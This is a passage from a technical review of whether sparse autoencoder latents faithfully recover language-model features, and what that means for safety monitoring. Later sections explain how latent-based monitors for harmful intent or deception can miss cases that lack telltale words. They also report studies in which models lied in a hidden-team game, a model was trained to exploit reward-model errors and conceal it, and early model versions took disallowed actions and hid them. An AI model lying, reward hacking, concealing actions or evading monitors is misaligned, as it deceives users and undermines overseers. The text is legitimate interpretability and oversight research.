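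This method identifies latents that repeatedly matter for predicting text, which is useful if one wants the same latents at different sparsity levels. It doesn't separate the latents that affect refusals from those that affect other predictions. Because each round retrains the decoder to reconstruct activations, the atoms can still be composites. If m and s always occur together, the method can keep a latent for c through every round.

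The method may also discard rare mechanisms. To combine scores across tokens, Martin-Linares and Ling take a high quantile, for example the value that 99 per cent of the scores don't exceed. A latent that is active on fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled tokens then gets a score of zero, however strongly it affects the output when it is active. A latent for harmful intent could easily be that rare in ordinary text.

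## How often do learned latents fail tests of recovery and causal effect?

Published failure rates for latents range from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent, mostly because the tests measure different things. Researchers can check a latent's direction only when they know the true features, which usually means using artificial data. On a real language model, they must use indirect measures, such as how well someone can describe a latent or what happens when the latent is changed.

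### Recovering known directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The features had random directions and switched on independently, with an average of 20 active per input. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the number of features and the average number active. In one version of the data, all features were equally frequent. In the other, their frequencies ranged from 6 per cent of inputs to about 3 in a million, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

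When the features were equally frequent, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. A BatchTopK autoencoder had atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none. Yet these three explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. When the frequencies were unequal, all four autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent. As in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, autoencoders could reconstruct activations well without learning the right atoms.

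The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent ones. Because the frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activations, and the most common 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. An autoencoder that misses nine features in ten may therefore still have the right atoms for half of all feature activations, but it is little help to someone looking for a rare feature.

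It isn't clear why TopK did so much better than BatchTopK, which differs only in setting its limit over a batch of inputs. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit for each input leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. But BatchTopK did learn the true features exactly in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smaller experiments.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four kinds of autoencoder on SynthSAEBench, the larger artificial data set with correlated and nested features. TopK again matched the true features best, with an average cosine of 0.64 at an L0 of 20 and 0.83 at an L0 of 100. Matryoshka came last, with 0.31 and 0.38. But Matryoshka had the best latents in the runs by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who created this benchmark, so the ranking probably depends on training settings and the measure of quality as well as the architecture.

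Korznikov and colleagues' test data packs unusually many features into few dimensions, which weakens their argument that more realistic data would only be harder because real features, unlike theirs, are not independent. By Wainwright's formula, an L1 code needs about 344 dimensions to pick out exactly the right 20 of 3,200 random atoms, and their data had only 100. Even someone who knew the true dictionary could not have used an L1 code to identify the active features reliably. For an autoencoder with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the formula gives about 1,870 dimensions at an L0 of 80 and 3,750 at an L0 of 160, and the model has 2,304. Real activations may therefore be less crowded than the test data, though nobody knows how many features they contain.

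Artificial data is too easy in other respects. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether latents that are active for one feature stay active when a second is added. On artificial data, if the autoencoder was wide enough, the latents active for two features together were close to the union of those active for each alone.

They then gave a real language model prompts such as "This is a shovel" and inserted up to five adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel." A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on the noun should remain active. Many didn't, and the changes in the active latents poorly matched human judgments of how much the concept had changed. The language model may represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel, or the autoencoder may break the two up differently. In either case, most artificial data doesn't capture this effect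 because it simply sums independent features.

### Latents that follow a property without controlling it

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on formal languages, a setting between artificial activations and real language. The three languages were matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. More than 99 per cent of the strings the models generated were valid. The directions inside such a model are unknown, but the grammar shows what the model has to track.

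In the arithmetic language, each operator comes before its operands, so the model has to track how many expressions are still missing. Menon and colleagues found a latent that fired when exactly one more was needed. If the model used this latent to count, setting it to a high value should make the model stop after one more expression. They set the latent to its largest observed value, to zero and to the negative of that largest value. In the four examples they list, the prompts needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model produced exactly that many under every setting.

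A latent that fired only on adjectives gave the same result. Setting it to a range of values while the model generated English sentences did not visibly change the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences.

These latents look like proxies, but the experiment doesn't show what they are proxies for. The model must represent the count somehow, because it finishes its expressions correctly. Its second layer may read the count from other directions in the same activation, or recompute it from the earlier tokens. The atom may also capture only a small part of the direction the model uses, so that even the largest setting changes too little.

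Menon and colleagues report that the latents they could interpret rarely had a causal effect, but they don't give a rate. When they added a term to the training loss that rewards latents for affecting the output, they often got latents that were interpretable and did have an effect. The networks therefore seem to have contained usable directions that training without the term had not selected.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* gives failure rates for a small network whose true feature directions are known. The network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and kept 22 of them. The audit matched each of the 22 with the most similar atom, presented the feature alone, set the matched latent to zero and measured the change in the network's output. It compared a good TopK autoencoder with 4 active latents to a deliberately poor one with 13.

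In the first run, the matched latent never fired for 2 of the 22 features in the good autoencoder and 17 of the 22 in the poor one. The paper's abstract presents the second figure, 77 per cent, as the failure rate among recovered features, defined as those with a cosine of at least 0.90, but the text names only one of the 17 that meets this threshold. When the author repeated the experiment with a fully deterministic program, the latent never fired for 2 of 22 recovered features in the good autoencoder and 3 of 18 in the poor one. These rates of 9 and 17 per cent are better estimates, though each comes from a single trained dictionary.

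All five failures have the same cause. The network stored some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and the audit ignored the sign of the cosine when it matched features with atoms. For example, one atom pointed along feature 1 and fired every time that feature was present. The audit also matched this atom with feature 8, which pointed the opposite way, because the cosine was −0.9997. A latent can't be negative, so the atom's latent never fired for feature 8. With signed cosines, the audit would have recorded that feature 8 had no atom of its own. The five cases therefore show a fault in a common scoring rule, not atoms that point the right way but don't fire. A sixth case, with a cosine of 0.92, appeared only on a different computer and did not involve such a pair.

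A latent that is useless for detecting a feature can still work well for steering it. With these atoms, forcing the latent for feature 1 to a negative value, which its encoder never produces, raised feature 8 in the output about 310 times as much as it changed the other features on average.

The audit also provides some of the clearest evidence of latents with specific effects. In the good autoencoder, the matched latent fired for 20 of the 22 features. Over all recovered features, the median effect of ablating a latent on its matched feature was 134 times the average effect on the others. The cosine predicted this specificity well in the good autoencoder (a correlation of 0.86) but less well in the poor one (0.47). It is therefore a weaker check on poor autoencoders, where researchers need one most.

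The same audit on GPT-2 small covered 83 concepts. Because the true directions in that model are unknown, the audit estimated each one from eight prompts with the concept and eight without, and lowered the required cosine to 0.5. Only 7 concepts passed, and for one of them the matched latent never fired. A sample of seven is too small to say much about real autoencoders.

### Random baselines on language models

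Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual quality measures can distinguish a trained autoencoder from a partly random one on real language models. They made three kinds of baseline. The first had fixed random atoms and a trained encoder. The second had trainable atoms, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third had a fixed random encoder, and only its thresholds and atoms were trained.

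They compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on four measures: the share of variance explained, interpretability (how well a written description of a latent predicts where it fires), sparse probing with the single best latent, and causal editing on the RAVEL benchmark. RAVEL tests, for example, whether replacing some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" makes the model output Japan as the country Paris is in but still output French as the language spoken there.

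In the headline comparison, which combines scores from more than one baseline, the baselines did about as well as fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The table shows the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
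|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Only the atoms that could move from their random starting directions matched full training on causal editing, and after moving they may no longer be fully random. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to it. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every feature is almost perpendicular to a given random direction, so an atom can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature.

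Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such an atom has practically no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature. But an edit doesn't need exact alignment, because it can work through the learned part of the atom while the random part has little effect. Similarly, steering with a composite of harmful intent (m) and violent vocabulary (s) causes refusals through m. When an edit swaps many latents at once, their learned parts can add up while the random parts partly cancel.

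With a stricter minimum cosine of 0.95, which leaves room for a learned component of at most 0.31, the causal editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. Bad atoms thus score surprisingly well on the editing benchmark, even if they are not really random.

The editing score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One baseline on Llama-3-8B did score 0.485, even though it explained none of the variance and its probe performed at chance. In the table, the fully trained autoencoder exceeded 0.5 by 0.22, and the one with fixed random atoms by only 0.05. At the other two layers tested, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even fully trained autoencoders scored between 0.51 and 0.53. The baselines come close to them there mainly because no autoencoder did much better than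 an edit that does nothing.

The interpretability score depends on when a latent fires, not on its atom. Baselines with fixed random atoms can still learn an encoder, so their high scores are not very surprising. When the encoder was random, only about 30 per cent of the latents scored above 0.7. Researchers can therefore use the score to detect a bad encoder, but not to check an atom's direction.

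Sparse probing has a different weakness. Each test picks the best of 73,728 latents, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many candidates, some will match a category by chance. The same selection problem lets a proxy rank first. They also compared trained autoencoders with baselines in 30 pairings for each measure. The trained autoencoders were significantly better at explaining variance in all 30, at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. So the baselines came close on several measures, but training usually helped.

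Experiments on untrained models give a separate reason to distrust interpretability scores. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. The latents were about as interpretable as those from trained models. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that untrained networks pass on information about their input, which a latent can then track.

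The benchmarks also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for autoencoders. Two measures that use ablation to remove a concept or a spurious correlation were so unreliable at their usual settings that Chanin advises against using them at all.

If a partly random autoencoder gets the same score as a trained one, the score doesn't show that the trained one has found the model's features. The trained latents may still be right, since a good dictionary and a bad one can both pass an easy test. Korznikov and colleagues draw the same conclusion and describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of autoencoder also train the three baselines and compare them with it on each measure.

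### Editing a computation that researchers already understand

A harder test did separate trained atoms from random ones. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used a task that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2 small in detail. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and has to continue with "Mary". Its computation depends on three attributes: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which comes first.

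Makelov and colleagues first built a supervised dictionary. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. To change "Mary" to another name, they subtracted the vector for "Mary" and added the vector for the new name. They compared the model's next word after this edit with its next word after they inserted the real activation from a prompt containing the new name. These edits worked well, which gave them a standard for judging autoencoders.

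The autoencoders had to make the same edits by removing at most one latent and adding at most one. TopK and gated autoencoders came close to the supervised dictionary. L1 autoencoders were clearly worse. An autoencoder with fixed random atoms also did significantly worse, unlike in *Sanity Checks*, where some measures showed near-ties. The difference may come from the strict limit on the edit. RAVEL learns which of all the latents to swap, so a dictionary with bad atoms can compensate by using many of them.

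An autoencoder with one latent for each combination of the three attributes could make any edit by swapping a single latent, which would replace the whole reconstruction without separating the attributes. To detect this, they also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed and compared it with the amount removed by the supervised edits.

This is good evidence that latents can control one attribute without disturbing others. But the successful autoencoders were trained only on sentences of this form, and the best TopK ones had exactly three active latents, matching the number of attributes. L1 autoencoders trained on ordinary web text did even worse at the edits than those trained on the task, and their reconstructions did a poor job of preserving the model's ability to do the task. The experiment also required knowing the right attributes in advance, and researchers had found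 these without an autoencoder. Someone searching for an unknown mechanism would not know which attributes to test, which sentences to train on, or how many latents should be active.

### What an ablation can miss

GPT-2's method for this task also illustrates why removing a latent may have no effect even if the model uses it. Three attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, copy the right name to the output. Eight backup heads can partly take over when the main ones stop working. If a researcher removes the signal that the main heads carry and the output barely changes, the model may still have been using that signal before it was removed. An ablation with no effect shows that the latent was not necessary under those conditions, but it may have been sufficient.

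The largest set of ablations gave mostly positive results. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that respond to a single word and its variants. For the causal tests, they selected latents whose atoms resembled the model's input vector for one word much more than for any other. They removed each latent wherever it was active and measured the model's score for that word. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of language model and autoencoder, the score fell significantly more than when they removed random latents of similar strength.

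However, the typical effect was small. About half of the sampled latents were for ordinary nouns, and removing one lowered the word's log-score by 0.06 on average, which reduces the word's odds by about 6 per cent if the other scores stay the same. Only 13 per cent of the noun latents had an effect larger than 0.1 in either direction. Removing a latent for numbers lowered the log-score by 0.52 on average, which reduces the odds by about 41 per cent. Some layers have hundreds of latents, so even a slight average effect can be statistically significant. The result of 178 out of 208 therefore doesn't show what share of latents matter much to the output.

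Cho and colleagues also selected latents in a way that made some effect likely. A direction that resembles a word's input vector often raises the output score for that word too, so subtracting it should lower the score even if the model does nothing else with the latent. To account for this, they compared the latents with others whose atoms were equally similar to an input vector. The effect remained significant in eight of nine cases, so similarity doesn't fully explain it.

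The test still shows that the latents are necessary only in quite a narrow sense. When a latent fires on the word "shovel", the test measures how strongly the model predicts "shovel" as the next word, not whether the latent is necessary for understanding the sentence.

The results also differed between families of autoencoders. After each ablation, Cho and colleagues applied the model's output matrix directly to the edited activation and checked how highly the word still ranked. The word stayed within twice its old rank for 96 to 98 per cent of latents in the LlamaScope autoencoders, compared with 62 to 71 per cent in most of the autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. They conclude that the LlamaScope latents are locally redundant, because other latents compensate when one is ablated.

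This redundancy differs from that of the backup heads in GPT-2. The check uses the same activation from which the latent was removed, so no later part of the model could have compensated. The rest of the activation must already have contained enough of the word's direction. The autoencoder may have split this direction among several latents or left part of it in the reconstruction error. In that case, the failure would come from the dictionary rather than the language model.

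A latent's causal effect depends partly on the autoencoder it comes from. In a comparison of autoencoders on the same language model, removing BatchTopK latents disturbed later layers more than removing latents for the same words from Google's JumpReLU autoencoders. But in a smaller comparison that changed only the activation function, removing JumpReLU latents had the larger effect on the word's rank. So the activation function can't explain the whole pattern, and other training choices must matter. A researcher who switches to another autoencoder therefore has to repeat the ablations.

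### Agreement between training runs

If autoencoders recovered the model's own features, two training runs on the same data should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of the two runs one to one to maximize the average cosine, once for the encoder directions and once for the atoms. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7.

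Separate training runs shared 42 per cent of their latents in autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the small model Pythia-160M, but only 30 per cent in those with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. The share fell when the autoencoders had more latents or allowed more of them to be active, and it rose with longer training. L1 autoencoders agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller L1 autoencoders had found over 90 per cent agreement. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises the later evidence as showing that often fewer than half of the latents stay the same from run to run.

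Latents with no close counterpart in the other run may still be true features. If a language model has more features than the autoencoder has latents, each run could learn a different selection of them. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well.

This explanation doesn't fit the data if every latent is equally likely to recur. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, and about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them had no partner in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42 per cent chance of reappearing in each run, the figure would be about 1 per cent. So some latents must appear in nearly every run, while others hardly ever recur. The latents that hardly ever recur could be rare features from a very large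 pool, or arbitrary mixtures.

Later work supports the idea of two groups. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable latents have weaker effects and tend to respond to infrequent surface patterns in the text. They still concentrate in subspaces that recur from run to run, so they are not just noise. Each run seems to divide the same subspace into different directions, as could happen with m and s if they always occurred together. In a toy model with known features, the runs recovered the right subspace but not the individual features within it.

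Too little training data makes the disagreement worse. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of the latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference's with much less data, so a researcher who stops training when the reconstruction looks good may stop long before the latents have stabilised.

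More data won't necessarily make two training runs learn the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the latents of two runs converge as the data grows, but only if the loss has a single best dictionary and training finds it. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens for their runs on Pythia-160M and still found that most latents were not shared. They attribute this result to the many local minima of the loss.

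Agreement between runs also doesn't establish that a latent is a feature of the language model, since all the runs can learn the same composite. But a latent that appears in only one run is a poor candidate until an ablation or steering experiment shows otherwise.

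## What does this mean for finding features that matter to safety?

People who monitor language models for safety want to find features for concepts such as deception, harmful intent and awareness of being tested. The errors that lead an autoencoder to learn a proxy are more likely for these concepts than for most.

Features that matter to safety are rare in ordinary text, and training gains little from a latent that is seldom active. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, almost all the features that autoencoders recovered were among the most frequent. Safety-relevant concepts also tend to come with distinctive words. Requests for help with violence mention weapons, and stories about deception contain words like "lied" and "betrayed". Features that often occur together are likely to end up in a shared latent. Even if they don't, a researcher who names a latent from the examples that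 activate it most strongly will see the concept and the vocabulary together.

The cases that matter most for safety are those where the text lacks telltale words. Someone who expects a refusal has a reason to phrase the request politely. A model that lies to its user doesn't normally write about lying, and a good lie may read exactly like a true statement. Awareness of being tested is easy to spot if the model writes "this looks like a test" in its reasoning, but a model can be aware without writing that. A model's text also reveals less as the model gets better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

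### What a silent latent is worth

Suppose that 1 per cent of the conversations a monitor reads involve harmful intent. The monitor relies on a single latent, which fires on 5 per cent of the harmless conversations. The latent responds to violent vocabulary, which occurs in 95 per cent of the harmful conversations, so it catches 95 per cent of them. If it stays silent, the probability of harmful intent is

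(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.05%

Silence therefore makes harmful intent about 19 times less likely than before, which sounds reassuring.

Now suppose the monitor moves to a different setting, where only 30 per cent of harmful conversations contain the vocabulary. Nothing changes for the harmless ones. The probability after silence is now

(0.01 × 0.70) / (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.74%

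This is barely below the 1 per cent we would assume without a monitor. In a million conversations, the monitor now misses 7,000 harmful ones, up from 500. If users learn to avoid the vocabulary altogether, a conversation on which the latent doesn't fire is slightly more likely to be harmful than average, at 1.05 per cent, because the latent still fires on some harmless conversations.

The operator might not notice the change. Most alarms were already false, so the share of conversations that trigger one falls only from 5.9 to 5.3 per cent. The chance that an alarm is right falls from 16 to 6 per cent. Someone can check an alarm by reading the conversation that triggered it, but nothing prompts them to check a conversation that should have triggered one and didn't.

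An ordinary evaluation in the first setting wouldn't have given much warning either. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 100 harmful ones, only 5 of which would lack the vocabulary. A latent for vocabulary would miss those 5, but a slightly unreliable latent for intent might also miss 5, spread at random over the 100, and get the same score.

A latent for a general concept may also fail to activate because a more specific latent has taken over its direction, so the general latent's inactivity doesn't show that the concept is absent.

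### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well latents detect harmful intent when the setting changes, compared with a linear probe trained on the whole activation vector. They expected a handful of interpretable latents to generalise better, because a probe that uses every dimension can more easily learn accidental patterns.

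The researchers used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The training prompts came from a public collection of harmful requests and another of harmless instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks (instructions meant to get past a model's refusals) to some harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained, so vocabulary alone was a poor guide to intent. The final test used different collections, jailbreaks and innocuous tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

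The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could even fit the training data. About 20 latents together classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

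Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation. With the standard autoencoder, this lowered AUROC by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction kept nearly all the information needed to recognise familiar kinds of harmful prompts, but lost some of what was needed to recognise unfamiliar ones. We would expect this if the dictionary represents the surface cues better than the intent, although the experiment doesn't show what information was lost.

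They offer several explanations and suspect that more than one is true. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary wouldn't help. The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions or represent them impurely. Or it may contain good latents for both the true signal and the accidental patterns, but the training data doesn't determine which ones a sparse probe should use. This would be the case with intent (m) and vocabulary (s) in the running example, where both latents are correct but only intent is relevant.

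The autoencoders did help find faults in the data. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the main comparison. The linear probe's excellent score is therefore partly due to the autoencoders, since a probe trained on the original data might have learned to detect punctuation. Probes can learn proxies just as latents can, and it is harder to tell what a probe has learned.

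### Probing on a wider range of tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked the same question about 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they tried several ordinary methods and kept the one that did best on validation data. They then repeated the selection with latent-based classifiers among the options. In Gemma-2-9B, this procedure selected a latent-based classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone. Latents gave no consistent advantage when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled.

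For eight tasks, they changed the test prompts, for instance by translating them. Latent-based classifiers often performed worse on the changed prompts than logistic regression on the raw activations. In one task, a single latent recognised sentences that mention a living room with a score of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. The latent had apparently learned the English words, since it didn't fire on the French phrase at all and was less active in all 15 other languages they tried than in English.

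The latent's automatic label was "mentions of living rooms", which is accurate for English text. When Kantamneni and colleagues asked another language model to rank latents by their relevance to the task, it ranked this one first. Discarding the latents that looked irrelevant raised the score on changed prompts by 0.02 in this task and 0.05 in another, far less than the change of language had lowered it. Checking that a label is sensible therefore does little to rule out a proxy when the surface cue and the concept have the same name.

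Other latents had more obvious faults. One distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with a score of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops. It could tell the texts apart because the ChatGPT texts in that collection ended with a full stop more often. Another latent fired on Italian concepts but was labeled as representing the names of scientific authors. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find the full-stop pattern with an ordinary classifier, by checking where in a large body of text it was most active.

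Comparisons of this kind depend on how strong the alternatives are. When latent-based classifiers could use every token of the prompt instead of only the last, they beat the ordinary methods on 19.6 per cent of tasks. That share fell to 8.7 per cent after the researchers gave the ordinary methods a good way to use every token too. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that early gains repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

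Both studies are evidence against using one latent, or a few, as the main detector of a known danger when labelled examples are available for a probe. Neither study shows that latents in general are proxies. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give only a small advantage over a good linear probe.

### Latents labelled as deception

Deception is harder to test directly because researchers need a situation in which the model clearly lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game with hidden teams. The model learns that it leads the villains, the other players demand to know its team, and it can win most easily by lying. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

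In public autoencoders for a Gemma model, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. Llama 3.3 70B went on lying about its team when steered with more than 100 latents whose labels concerned deception, even at the lowest and highest values the tool allowed. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

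These labels come from texts in which the latents are active, and texts *about* deception are much easier to find than texts in which the author is deceiving the reader. The latents may accurately detect deception as a topic. But a false claim to be on the other team doesn't mention deception, so we shouldn't expect a latent for that topic to fire.

But the experiment can't rule out that the labels were wrong, that the edits were too weak, or that the decision to lie depends on many latents together. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They don't report how often each latent fired, and they tested some models only a few times.

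In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a language model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. Average latent activity clearly separated cases where the model made the trade from those where it refused. They suggest that the latents capture ethical decision-making. However, the labels of the most discriminating latents describe the subject and format of trading texts: "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". The separation could arise because some prompts look more like trade orders than others, and the experiment included no intervention to distinguish the two explanations.

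### Where autoencoders have helped

The most encouraging results come from blind investigations. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a team led by Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the reward model that scores its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four groups of researchers then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three groups identified the hidden objective, using autoencoders along with behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth group, which had no access to the model's internals or its training data, failed.

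The successful groups had several advantages at once, so their success doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed. The task also suited a search by topic, because the model had learned its objective partly from documents that openly discussed the reward model's errors. A model that acquired a bad objective without reading about it could be harder to catch this way.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) makes a stronger causal case. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers looked for latents that had become more active after such training, then steered with them. The most influential latent normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening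 it in the retrained models reduced them. Steering in both directions rules out a latent that merely accompanies the behaviour, but a mixture that contains the true cause could pass the same test.

Anthropic also uses such features in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes episodes in which early versions of the model took disallowed actions and hid them. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes. Such activations can help investigators interpret an incident they have already found. To use the same features to detect new incidents, they would also need to know how often the features fail to activate when a model conceals something.

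### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues argue that the good and bad results come from two different kinds of task. In probing and steering, the researcher specifies a concept and the method has to detect it or produce it. Simple methods usually work better for this. Peng and colleagues cite a study of 500 concepts by Wu and colleagues, in which prompting and fine-tuning both steered models better than latents did. In discovery, the researcher has a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and wants a list of concepts that might answer it. A linear probe can't supply that list, because someone has to name the concept before training the probe.

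They also suggest that latents do worse at detection because an autoencoder's code can't contain more information about the input than the activation from which the encoder computes it, and usually contains less. They note a growing number of positive results for latents on known concepts, and they don't claim that latents are useless there.

The distinction fits the evidence above quite well. It also fits how much error each use can tolerate. Someone searching for an explanation needs one good lead and can discard the bad ones, whereas a monitor has to work on nearly every case. A proxy can be a good lead, as the question-mark latent was when it revealed a fault in the data, though it had nothing to do with harmful intent. However, the researcher may mistake the lead for the explanation and stop there. Once someone has discovered a concept, they can collect labelled examples of it and train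 a linear probe to monitor for it.

Failing to find a latent for a feature is much weaker evidence than finding one. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* gives an example from physics, where the researchers could check the answer. They studied a network that processes signals from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. No latent in the network's final layer tracked the depth of an event in the ice, but one in the second layer did, with an AUROC of 0.986. Similarly, a linear probe on the final layer could predict which of the network's estimates would be badly wrong (0.925), but no single latent passed the tests for this. An auditor who finds no latent for deception in one dictionary therefore can't conclude that the model has no such feature.

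The large laboratories have become less committed to decomposing models completely. Smith and colleagues reported that their team was deprioritizing fundamental research on autoencoders but would keep them as a tool. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's wider shift from reverse-engineering networks to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

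A year later, Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic. The interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but this has proved difficult. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Among other reasons, Lindsey says the team needs to investigate real incidents and worries that a model's written reasoning will reveal less of its thinking. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

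This is a decision about priorities, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) still included work on a new type developed by researchers in its fellowship programme.

### Checks for a candidate latent

Researchers can test a promising latent in stages. The neutrino study is a good model because it fixed its criteria in advance and reported the candidates that failed. It divided a million simulated events into separate sets for training the autoencoder, checking its reconstruction, finding candidates, confirming them and testing their effects. One concept it looked for was a clean event, in which almost none of the light pulses are of a noise-prone type.

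**Association on held-out data.** The researchers ranked the 1,024 latents by how well they separated clean events from noisy ones, then tested the chosen candidates on new events without choosing again, because the best of many latents will look good partly by luck. The leading candidate, latent 640, scored 0.913 on the first set and 0.911 on the second. A latent that passes this check predicts the concept in data of the same kind, which is enough to rank conversations for human review but not to justify naming the latent after the concept.

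Clean events tend to be brighter than noisy ones, so a latent could separate the two by brightness alone. The researchers therefore compared clean and noisy events that were similar in brightness, number of pulses and direction. The table shows some of the candidate latents. Its third column gives the share of clean events among a latent's strongest 1 per cent of activations, divided by their share among all events.

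| Latent | AUROC | Clean events among strongest activations | AUROC after matching | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.913 | 15.4 times | 0.818 | Accepted |
| 946 | 0.601 | 15.2 times | 0.510 | Rejected |
| 751 | 0.631 | 6.1 times | 0.550 | Rejected |
| 973 | 0.561 | 2.1 times | 0.561 | Rejected |

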